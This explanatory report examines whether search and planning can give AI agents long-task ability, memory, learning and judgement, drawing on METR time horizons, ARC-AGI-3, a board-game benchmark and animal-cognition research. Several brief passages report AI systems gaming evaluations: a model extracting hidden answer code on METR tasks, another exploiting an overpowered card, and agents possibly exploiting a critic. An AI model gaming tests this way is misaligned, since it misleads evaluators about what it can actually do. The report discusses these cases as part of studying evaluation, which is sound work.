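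The formula assumes that nobody repairs an error. If the worker repairs nine errors in ten, the chance of an unrepaired error falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent per step, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises to about 90 per cent. The chance of success still declines exponentially with the number of steps, but ten times more slowly. Over 1,000 steps, it is about 37 per cent, compared with about 1 in 23,000 without repairs.

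Irreversible actions limit how much an agent gains from repairing its errors afterwards. Suppose it makes an error on 1 per cent of steps, one error in five cannot be undone, and it repairs nine in ten of the rest. Its chance of completing 100 steps is then about 76 per cent. Repairing every reversible error would raise this only to about 82 per cent. Further improvement requires making fewer errors, so this is where predicting the consequences of actions beforehand is worth the effort.

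LeCun's argument therefore holds for a system that never goes back to correct its errors, but it doesn't show that language models must be such systems. Reasoning models correct themselves, and an agent that runs its code gets external evidence of its errors. A "step" is also much larger than a token, and many unlucky token choices change only the wording. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) credits the progress of recent agents mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, which are the two quantities in this calculation.

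### What METR's time horizons measure

That paper, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the best-known measure of the length of tasks that agents can complete. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent on the same tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, it fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 per cent. This length is the time people need, and agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster.

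METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. (METR corrected an error in its method that March, so its current figures differ somewhat.)

METR attaches many caveats to these numbers. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. The people it timed were also new to each task, so a "two-hour task" would take a new employee two hours, but someone who knows the project may need far less. Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest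 had estimates. METR also warned in May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks.

Outside analysts have mostly confirmed the trend but questioned the human task times used to measure it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about these times changes the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but that a systematic error in them could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

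Agents can also raise their scores by cheating. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had run in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

### Testing the accumulation argument

METR's figures allow a rough test of whether agents fail because errors accumulate at a steady rate. If an agent had the same chance of a fatal error in each minute's worth of work, its chance of completing a task of length *t* would be 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* is its 50 per cent horizon. It would have an 80 per cent chance of completing a task of length 0.32 × *h*.

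METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50 per cent horizon at 289 minutes. If the model failed at a steady rate throughout a task, its 80 per cent horizon would be about 93 minutes, but *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, which reproduces METR's announcement, gives it as 27 minutes. The table below compares the steady failure rate with the curve that passes through METR's two figures.

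| Time the task takes a person | Success with a steady failure rate | Success on the curve through METR's figures |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 minutes | 98% | 88% |
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 33% |

Opus 4.5 failed short tasks more often than a steady failure rate predicts, and it should succeed at long tasks more often than that rate predicts. The estimates are imprecise, as the 95 per cent interval for the task length at which it succeeds half the time ran from under two hours to over 20. But a commenter on the announcement found a similar pattern: Opus 4.5 had solved about a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours and about half of those that take 4 to 16. Many tasks in the shorter group were in cybersecurity, so the kind of work seems to have mattered more than its length.

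METR's results for GPT-5 support this explanation. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, only one task in 64 would have six successes, and only one in 64 would have six failures. So the model could reliably do some of these tasks and could not do others at all. Errors may still accumulate within a task, but at rates that vary greatly between tasks.

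OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives similar figures for the company's own research work. It estimates that in October 2026, agents working alone completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. If failures came at a steady rate, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so 46 per cent would fall to about 21 per cent, much lower than the reported 35 per cent. Success again depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents completed 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

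This evidence weakens the case that long tasks pose a single problem that better planning would solve. An agent that lacks a particular skill may fail ten minutes into a task however well it plans. Better checking and replanning can help more on tasks where the agent's results vary between attempts.

Agents also do worse on real work than on METR's tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents at Google reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about nine minutes. For OpenAI he gets about 16 minutes, even after allowing for researchers who gave the agents vague or impossible tasks. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, reaches the same success rate on four-hour tasks. Some gap was predictable, since people who know a project work much faster than the newcomers METR timed. METR had expected the difference to be as much as tenfold,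 but Naam finds that extrapolations from its benchmark are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks for a November 2026 update (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

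### Better scaffolds or better models

In early 2023, programmers began to build scaffolds that turned GPT-4 into an agent. The most famous, AutoGPT, had the model split a user's goal into smaller ones, act on one of them (for instance by searching the web), judge whether it had succeeded, and move on. It also saved notes to files and retrieved them when they seemed relevant. Enthusiasts thought language models were already an excellent System 1, and that scaffolds would add the missing System 2. They expected memory, tools and self-monitoring to reinforce one another. They also expected individuals and small companies to contribute much of the progress, because writing a scaffold costs far less than training a model.

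AutoGPT worked poorly. It repeated the same steps, got sidetracked and wrote faulty code. The enthusiasts expected simple additions to fix this, such as regularly asking the model whether it was repeating itself.

They were right that agents would work in a loop with tools and notes, as agents still do in 2026, but they seem to have been wrong about where most of the improvement would come from. Epoch AI notes that METR ran most of its models in the same general-purpose scaffold, so the growth in time horizons mainly reflects better models. When METR switched evaluation software in January 2026, the horizons of the three models it compared on its new task set changed by no more than three minutes. But both set-ups were fairly simple, so this doesn't show how much an elaborate planning scaffold could add.

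Laule and colleagues varied both the scaffold and the model on the same 106 problems, which makes their experiment unusually helpful here.

| Method | Language model | Problems solved |
|---|---|---:|
| PDDLCoder | DeepSeek v4 Flash | 95 |
| Chain of thought, no planner | DeepSeek v4 Flash | 79 |
| PDDLCoder with only file-editing tools | DeepSeek v4 Flash | 68 |
| PDDLCoder's tools in a fixed order | DeepSeek v4 Flash | 60 |
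| NL2Plan, an earlier system | DeepSeek v4 Flash | 48 |
| VML_PDDL, an earlier system | DeepSeek v4 Flash | 37 |
| PDDLCoder | Gemma 4 31b | 65 |
| PDDLCoder | gpt-oss-120b | 56 |
| PDDLCoder | Qwen 3.6 35b | 11 |
| PDDLCoder | GLM 4.7 Flash | 1 |
| PDDLCoder | Llama 4 Scout | 0 |

The total ranged from 37 to 95 across methods when the model was held constant, and from 0 to 95 across models when the method was held constant. The weakest models gained nothing from the planner because they could rarely write a file it would accept, and they often repeated the same invalid correction until they ran out of rounds. Two of the earlier planning scaffolds made DeepSeek's model perform worse than it did with no scaffold.

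The fixed-order result is the most relevant to the hopes of 2023. The fixed-order version had the same tools as PDDLCoder, but the program decided when to use each one. It solved 60 problems, compared with 95 when the model decided. Laule and colleagues did not give the two versions equal budgets, and another fixed order might do better. Still, the result suggests that a capable model is better at deciding what to do next than a script written in advance, and therefore that the model itself now provides some of the "System 2" that scaffolds were meant to supply.

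Scaffolds can still greatly affect how well the best models perform. ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the ARC puzzles, puts an agent in unfamiliar game-like environments, where it must learn what its actions do by trying them. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard scaffold and 99.9 per cent with another that relied on OpenAI's own software. It also took about half as many actions per level as people did, which is good evidence that a system built on a language model can learn an unfamiliar transition rule from few observations. The environments are closed and always respond in the same way to the same action, so they are easier to learn than a website or a kitchen. The second scaffold added a better way of managing the model's context, the text available to it as it works, which is closer to memory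 than to search.

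## Memory, learning and judgement: whether search can supply them

A model could plan perfectly and still forget every customer it had dealt with. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists the other abilities that general intelligence would need. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from over a century of test results. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches a well-educated adult in the range and level of these abilities, and makes each of ten broad abilities worth 10 points.

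| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Planning is worth one point, as part of on-the-spot reasoning, and GPT-5 already has it. Of the 43 points it lacks, 22 are for some form of memory. But the sample planning problem is a small one, fitting three cities into 14 days given the direct flights and a date to meet a friend. GPT-5 failed 155 of the 360 competition problems in Corrêa and colleagues' tests, so full marks for planning don't show that it plans well enough.

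How the points are allotted is also a matter of choice. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent, whatever it scores elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a model with 90 points and no long-term storage would be badly impaired, and recommend reporting the whole profile of scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the profile covers many fields but doesn't require a system to cope with conditions unlike any it has met.

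The scores are old, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relies on them. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind have proposed a similar profile of ten faculties in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which would use tasks kept out of the models' training.

### Lasting memory

The memory tests require a model to recall, for example, the name of someone it met yesterday, or to produce a balance sheet in the format agreed earlier in the week. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero because nothing they learn in one conversation reliably carries over to the next. Developers freeze a model's weights after training, before they release it.

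More search can't make a program retain what it learned in an earlier search. Suppose a program spends an hour looking for the best delivery route and learns that the Dover ferry is always full on Fridays. It returns the route and deletes the search tree. The following Friday it has to find out about the ferry again, however long it searched the first time.

The results of a search can be saved as notes or in the model's weights. Notes are easy to add, and people rely on them too, but Hendrycks and colleagues regard the usual arrangements as workarounds. Filling the context with everything that has happened so far takes a lot of computation, and they don't think it will scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated knowledge. They also don't accept retrieving facts from a database as a substitute for learning from experience. This seems a little harsh on notes, since a user won't care where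 the memory is kept as long as it works. In practice, though, a note preserves only what its writer thought worth recording, and it is useless if nobody knows to look for it.

Changing the weights is closer to how people learn, and AlphaZero's network learned from its own searches in this way. Language-model developers can also train a model on solutions that search has found, but they normally do this before a release. Educating Silicon's *System 3 thinking*, an essay from early 2025, discusses a way to change the weights while answering a question. A program makes a temporary copy of the model, trains it on variants of the question, uses it to answer and then deletes it, so what the copy learned is usually lost.

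The essay gives several reasons why companies don't simply keep the changes. Training needs an extra pass backwards through the network to calculate how each weight contributed to an error, and the hardware that serves customers is often not built for it. A model that keeps training may also lose old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Companies test a fixed version for safety, and the test would no longer apply to a model that changed every day. Training a small set of additional weights while the original ones stay frozen might avoid some of these problems. They are all serious problems of cost and engineering, but none shows that lasting memory needs a new kind of network.

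### Learning from experience

A system can keep perfect records and still learn nothing from them. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested this with Earthborne Rangers, a wilderness exploration game obscure enough that models are unlikely to have learned it in training. Players can achieve up to 21 objectives, and an experienced player reported achieving 20. Each model played the same opening section up to 30 times, took notes, and was told that only the last fifth of its games would count.

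In July 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 games. They kept making the same tactical mistakes. Threats in the game cause "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. When Epoch gave the models an expert's written advice, they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so poor notes were not the whole problem. (A more detailed guide later helped more.)

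The models also explored too little. The main choices in building a deck give 32 broad types, yet each model used a single type in at least half of its practice games. A search program could easily make a model try others. But only 24 of the 30 games in a run are for practice, so even a program that never repeated a type could not try them all. A good player has to work out from a few games why a deck failed and what that implies about untried decks.

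That result was soon out of date. Epoch began to measure how much practice helped by comparing each model's best score from the last two of ten games with its best score when it played only two. In July, the difference was zero or negative. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, practice added five objectives to Claude Opus 5.5's score in one setting, and two or three to the scores of other leading models. The models still learned through notes, so this gap, at least, has begun to close without any change to how models store what they learn.

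The gap has not closed completely. Epoch AI found that agents gained little more from playing 18 games than from playing ten, and an outside audit in July found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes. A jump in scores can also have a narrow cause. In October, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored perfectly in over half of its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card. Epoch banned the card because it let players avoid most of the skills the test was meant to measure, although the best human tester had used it too.

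### ARC-AGI-3 with and without its earlier reasoning

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 allow a more direct comparison of memory with deliberation, because the scaffold changed while the model and the games stayed the same. In these games, the player has to work out both what its actions do and what the goal is.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two scaffolds, or harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests, and uses compaction, which condenses a conversation that has grown too long. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

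| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. Extra computation can't explain this difference. In the cases that both harnesses solved, the adapter used 49 per cent fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times faster. For this model, keeping its earlier reasoning helped far more than reasoning for longer each time.

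These results don't separate the effect of memory from that of planning, because the hidden reasoning that the adapter preserves may include half-finished plans as well as guesses about the rules. A player that loses these must plan afresh at every request and may choose a different plan each time, as Ruoss and colleagues' chess network sometimes did. Even in the "none" setting, Astra could still plan in its visible notes or its activations. Every adapter score was also above 96 per cent, which left little room for extra deliberation to help. To separate the two effects, someone would have to preserve the rules that Astra had inferred but delete its plans, or the reverse, and outsiders can't do that because they can't read the hidden reasoning.

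The result is even weaker evidence about lasting memory, because the test doesn't require Astra to remember a game a week later. It is also easy to misuse, as TNW admits its launch coverage did by comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair comparison between companies. The adapter may be fairer for comparing Astra with people, who remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

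### New concepts

ARC-AGI-3 counts how many actions a player needs, as well as whether it finishes. This follows from Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, its amount of experience and how different the new tasks are from the old ones. By this definition, high skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data. AlphaGo Zero, for example, needed millions of games to become strong.

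With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra completed 96 per cent of levels in fewer actions than the median person who completed the same level. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people. The action count leaves out what Astra learned in training, which Chollet's definition would count as prior knowledge.

Chollet has long argued that progress requires program search guided by a neural network. Neural networks recognise patterns quickly but are unreliable at combining ideas exactly in an unfamiliar problem. Program search combines ideas exactly but has too many combinations to try, so the network can narrow these to the most promising. GPT-4o did this when Greenblatt had it write thousands of programs for each ARC puzzle.

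Such a search can explore only combinations of what its proposer can express. Suppose a language has 100 basic operations and the solution takes three steps. A computer can try all million three-step programs in seconds. If the language lacks one of the three operations needed, and replacing it takes eight others, the program becomes ten steps long. There are 10^20 programs of that length, and trying them all at a million a second would take about three million years. A general programming language can still express the solution in principle, as it can any rule a computer can follow, but an unguided search has almost no chance of finding it without the concept that would make it short.

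A search can extend its own vocabulary, however, if it saves the useful pieces it finds. DreamCoder, a program-learning system from 2020, found pieces that recurred in its solutions and added them to its library, so that later solutions could use them as single steps. Astra did something similar when it could run code. In one maze-like game, it wrote a program to find routes, added the rules of combat, and then modelled the moving patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened.

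These tools were new and made for an unfamiliar game, but they used route-finding and simulation, which are old ideas in programming. ARC Prize built the environments to require only basic knowledge that people share, so success at them shows that a model can combine familiar concepts quickly. It is little evidence of whether a model could invent a concept as unfamiliar as natural selection was in 1800, which no benchmark discussed here tests.

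Educating Silicon doubts that longer chains of thought would be enough. It found the reasoning models of early 2025 good at grinding through problems but lacking in creative insight. It compares human insight to the answer that comes while someone is walking the dog, after days of failure, and guesses, largely from introspection, that this happens because the brain keeps adjusting its connections as it works. The impression that models only grind is also dated, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. But proofs can be checked exactly, and a solution to an old problem may combine known ideas in a way nobody had tried.

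### Knowing what is worth thinking about

Even with the right concepts, a person has to decide which line of thought to pursue and when to stop. Psychologists call this metacognition, which *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) defines as the ability to monitor, assess and regulate one's own thinking. In *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*, Seth Herd argues that a lack of metacognitive skills explains much of why language models seem clever in some situations and incompetent in others. His examples of such skills include double-checking a calculation before relying on it, making the best case against a favoured conclusion, and estimating how much a conclusion matters before moving on. People usually do these things without noticing.

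Herd relies mainly on a study by Kargupta and colleagues, *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025). They compared the chains of thought of 18 models with recordings of people thinking aloud about the same problems. In Herd's summary, people spent much more time thinking about their own approach and reached abstract ideas sooner, so their reasoning was much shorter. As problems became less structured, models used fewer strategies when they needed more, and often repeated checks they had already done.

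Explicit search already involves a little metacognition, because the program chooses which branch to extend and when to stop. To do this, it needs a score for each branch. A program could also search over questions to think about, but it would need a score for each question, and more search can't supply the scores that guide it. AlphaZero could learn its scores from the results of finished games, but most questions people think about have no similar record of results.

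Training might still help where search can't. Herd expects the gap to narrow soon, partly because models seem to contain information about their own reliability that they don't use. One group trained a simple classifier on models' activations to predict whether an answer was correct, and used it to stop the reasoning early without losing accuracy. Another group found that modest training in criticism greatly improved results on hard maths problems. Without that training, the models had kept repeating the same error.

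Other results are less encouraging. When Kargupta and colleagues prompted models to use the kind of thinking that best suited a problem, performance fell almost as often as it rose, and it tended to fall most in weaker models. On AbstentionBench, a test of unanswerable questions, reasoning models were often worse than ordinary ones at declining to answer. Some expressed doubt in their chain of thought but then answered confidently. Herd also suspects that ordinary training is poorly suited to teaching models to manage their thinking, since people seldom write down how they manage theirs, and reinforcement learning may mostly select habits that a model already has. His claim about the importance of metacognition is still a hypothesis, and the study behind it used open models that the leading ones have since overtaken.

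### Research judgement

Research demands most of these abilities at once, and a program can rarely check the result. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving a different kind of data than before. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, web access and graphics processors for experiments. Members of the original research teams then reviewed each agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

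The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the eleven colleagues who predicted the outcome beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first hypotheses resembled those of the original teams. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The other objected that the agent had concluded that no signal inside the model could work after testing only a few and finding them useless.

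Some of this looks like a failure of search. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the remaining 110 or so building up a paper about its negative result. Both agents backtracked on details but never restarted the project, though they could have launched fresh copies of themselves with no knowledge of the failed attempts. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

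A search program could have forced the agents to restart, but it would have helped less than it seems, because they rejected their hypotheses after weak tests on small, artificial or hand-picked data. A program that tried 20 hypotheses this way might reject 20 good ones. The agents would first need better judgement about what counts as a fair test.

The agents did have a critic, a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. It never accepted a draft in about 15 rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. But it listed the fatal ones among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at doing it, in which case their verdicts could be used to train better researchers. But they acknowledge that both papers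 were bad, so a critic that rejected everything would have had the same record. Running the same critic on the original teams' papers would be a simple first test of whether it can tell good research from bad.

Whether a better model would succeed is an open question. Reasoning helped, since pilot runs without it produced much worse papers, but the underlying failures were the same. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold repeated most of them, although that agent did use some real data and spent its whole budget in about two days. An attempt to have Claude Fable 5 improve the original scaffold achieved little. The experiment covered only two papers. The reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the submissions. The agents also had to submit a paper and couldn't report failure instead. Kirgis and colleagues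 disclose that some of the core team were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway fashion. The team had not tested the strongest models of late 2026 and plans to repeat the experiment with newer ones.

If a critic can tell good research from bad, developers could train agents on its verdicts without inventing a new kind of system, though the agents might learn to exploit the critic's mistakes.

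## What deliberation evolved to do

Biologists and psychologists disagree about why animals evolved the ability to deliberate when habits and reflexes are much faster. The disagreement is hard to follow because many writers equate deliberation with consciousness and use "consciousness" in more than one sense.

### Three things that usually occur together

Suppose a man has a toothache. He can weigh whether to call a dentist now or wait until Monday, which is deliberate processing. He can also mention the pain to his wife or remember it the next day, because information about it is available for speech, memory and reasoning. Philosophers call this availability access consciousness. The tooth also hurts, and this felt experience is called phenomenal consciousness.

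*The evolutionary functions of consciousness* (Fitch, Allen and Roskies, 2025), the introduction to a Royal Society theme issue, points out that access and phenomenal consciousness may be two aspects of one biological process. But an animal might plan without feeling anything, or feel pain without being able to plan, so a use for planning, access consciousness or phenomenal consciousness is not automatically a use for the other two.

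*Dual-process theories and consciousness* (Shea and Frith, 2016) separates the question of whether information is conscious from the question of whether processing is automatic or deliberate. The labels System 1 and System 2 tend to merge the two.

| | Automatic processing | Deliberate processing |
|---|---|---|
| Information is not conscious | Type 0: correcting a reach in mid-movement | Possibly nothing |
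| Information is conscious | Type 1: giving the first answer that comes to mind | Type 2: working the answer out |

A well-known arithmetic problem shows the difference between type 1 and type 2 thinking. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents. They are aware of the question and of their answer, but not of how they got it. Anyone who stops to check will find that the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball actually costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

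Type 0 processing can be more accurate than conscious judgement. People who look at the inside of a hollow mask see an ordinary face bulging towards them, and they misjudge the position of small targets stuck to it. But when they reach for a target quickly, their hand goes to the right place. Type 0 processing uses only a narrow range of information, however, which the person has usually had long practice using. Shea and Frith suggest that consciousness makes it easier to combine information from areas that the person has not connected before. Combining this information makes the computation harder, so people either take a shortcut (type 1) or work through it step by step (type 2).

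Planning seems to belong to type 2. In experiments, people who do a second mental task while making choices rely more on habit and less on predicted consequences.

Shea and Frith doubt that any task strictly requires consciousness. They compare consciousness to arranging books by subject and author, which makes many searches easier, though a patient reader could find any book on a disordered shelf. So even if an experiment shows that people can do a task unconsciously, consciousness may still help with it. Because they define "conscious" to include both access and felt experience, their scheme can't show which of the two helps.

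### Planning an escape

One account holds that deliberation evolved for planning movements. Its most detailed support comes from a simulation in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020). The paper starts from vertebrates' move onto land, which began about 380 million years ago and let them see about a hundred times as far as they could in water. A fish that spots a predator may have about a second to react, while a land animal may have time to compare several escape routes. Trees and rocks also give the land animal more routes to compare.

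The simulation puts a prey and a predator on a grid of 15 × 15 squares. The prey has to reach a safe square at least 14 moves away. The predator moves on average one and a half times as fast as the prey. On each turn, it has a 75 per cent chance of chasing the prey and otherwise moves at random.

Some prey planned using a version of Monte Carlo tree search adapted for hidden information. Before each move, the prey simulated up to 5,000 future states, enough to look about six moves ahead. When it couldn't see the predator, it kept track of where the predator might be and planned for a sample of those positions. It replanned after every move.

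Other prey followed habits, which were complete routes that planning prey had used to escape in the same setting. The program was more likely to choose routes that had worked well before, but the prey then followed the chosen route to the end whatever the predator did.

The first experiment simulated open water, with no obstacles and a prey that could see one to five squares ahead. The second simulated land, where the prey could see any distance unless an obstacle was in the way. Mugan and MacIver measured clutter with an entropy formula, and this report converts their values into the share of squares blocked.

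| Setting | Planning compared with habit |
|---|---|
| Open water, at every range of sight | No detectable difference |
| Land, up to 5% of squares blocked | No detectable difference |
| Land, about 8 to 15% blocked | Planning clearly better |
| Land, about 19 to 32% blocked | No detectable difference |

In open settings, the prey that survived nearly always kept to the edge of the grid, so a stored route worked about as well as a new plan. Heavy clutter also left few good routes. Terrain between these extremes had patches of open ground next to patches of cover, and the best move depended on what the predator had just done. Prey that planned hid behind obstacles, moved back and forth out of sight and drew the predator the wrong way. When the researchers limited the prey's sight to five squares or fewer there, planning lost its advantage and did no better than habit had done with long sight.

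Prey that followed habits in enclosed areas and planned only when they entered well-connected ones survived about as often as prey that planned before every move.

Two features of the set-up favoured planning. The planning prey had a perfect map and an accurate model of how the predator chose its moves, whereas a real animal has to learn both and will sometimes be wrong. The habits also could not adjust once they had begun. Real habits can be more flexible, because an animal can learn to turn left whenever a predator appears on its right without imagining any future. Mugan and MacIver had a good reason to base the habits on the planner's successful routes, since this gave both kinds of prey similar knowledge. But part of planning's advantage may have come simply from being able to change course.

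All the planners could change course at every move, and those that simulated more states survived more often, especially in the partly cluttered terrain. Looking further into possible futures therefore helped in itself. Still, a planner that simulates only one state chooses almost blindly, so it is a poor stand-in for an animal with well-practised reactions.

The account also doesn't fit the history of life perfectly. Many reptiles live on land and see well, but there is less evidence of planning in reptiles than of mental maps. Mugan and MacIver suggest that planning also needs a large, warm brain that computes quickly. They think planning probably began in calmer situations, such as finding a way around a new territory by smell, and that seeing farther later let animals use it to deal with moving predators and prey.

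### Imagined routes in living animals

In *A short natural history of mental time travels*, Osvath and Johansson (2024) give more weight to food, favouring the hypothesis that the brains of warm-blooded animals evolved to simulate options mainly so that the animals could find enough to eat. Warm-blooded animals use about 20 times as much energy as cold-blooded ones, and have at least 20 times as many neurons as cold-blooded land vertebrates of the same size. An animal that remembers where food was, and in what weather or at what time of day, can compare several places before walking to any of them.

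The best evidence that animals plan comes from rats in mazes. In the 1930s Edward Tolman noticed that rats often paused at a fork and looked in each direction before choosing. He proposed that they were trying out the options in their heads. Researchers have since recorded place cells in rats, neurons in the hippocampus that normally fire when the animal is in a particular place. While a rat hesitates at a fork, these cells fire in patterns that represent the routes ahead. Mugan and MacIver point out that this happens where a path opens into a well-connected area, which is also where their simulated prey needed to plan.

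These findings count against the psychologist Endel Tulving's claim that only humans can travel mentally in time, by reliving the past or imagining the future. Tulving introduced the idea of episodic memory, which is memory of particular events in one's own life. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* (Bennett, 2021) finds strong evidence that episodic memory evolved separately in mammals, birds and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses. If so, it has been useful to animals with very different bodies and ways of life.

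The place-cell recordings are good evidence that rats represent possible routes at the fork, but weak evidence that they are aware of doing so. LeDoux (2025), in *What the functions of consciousness are*, warns against inferring feelings from behaviour. A rat in danger freezes and its heart speeds up, but evidence is mounting that the brain circuits controlling these responses are not the ones that produce the feeling of fear in people. Rats, unlike people, also can't say which of their responses were conscious.

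### Thinking in order to talk and cooperate

Masicampo and Baumeister (2013), in *Conscious thought does not guide moment-to-moment actions*, argue that deliberation is mainly useful in social life. Their subject is conscious thought, such as reflecting, reasoning and imagining. They consider it largely unique to humans, but accept that people share felt experience with most other animals.

They begin with evidence that conscious thought controls immediate action poorly. People often misidentify the causes of their own behaviour. In one series of experiments, researchers used sleight of hand to swap what participants had chosen for something else, then asked them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice the switch and readily gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Benjamin Libet found that brain activity leading to a simple movement began before people were aware of deciding to make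 it.

Some of their other evidence has held up less well. They cite a study in which reading words related to achievement made people work harder at later tasks without knowing why, but Christine Harris and colleagues twice failed to reproduce that kind of effect in 2013. The general point doesn't depend on that study, since people walk without consciously choosing which muscles to tighten.

In their view, conscious thought affects action indirectly, through simulation. Someone who has to tell her manager that a plan is bad can imagine the meeting beforehand. Different parts of her mind can respond to the imagined scene, one with fear of a quarrel and another with concern for her colleagues, and she can find better words. Conscious thought also puts ideas in order, as a sentence does, which lets people tell each other what they think. A group that shares its thoughts can correct one person's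 mistake, agree on a plan and divide the work.

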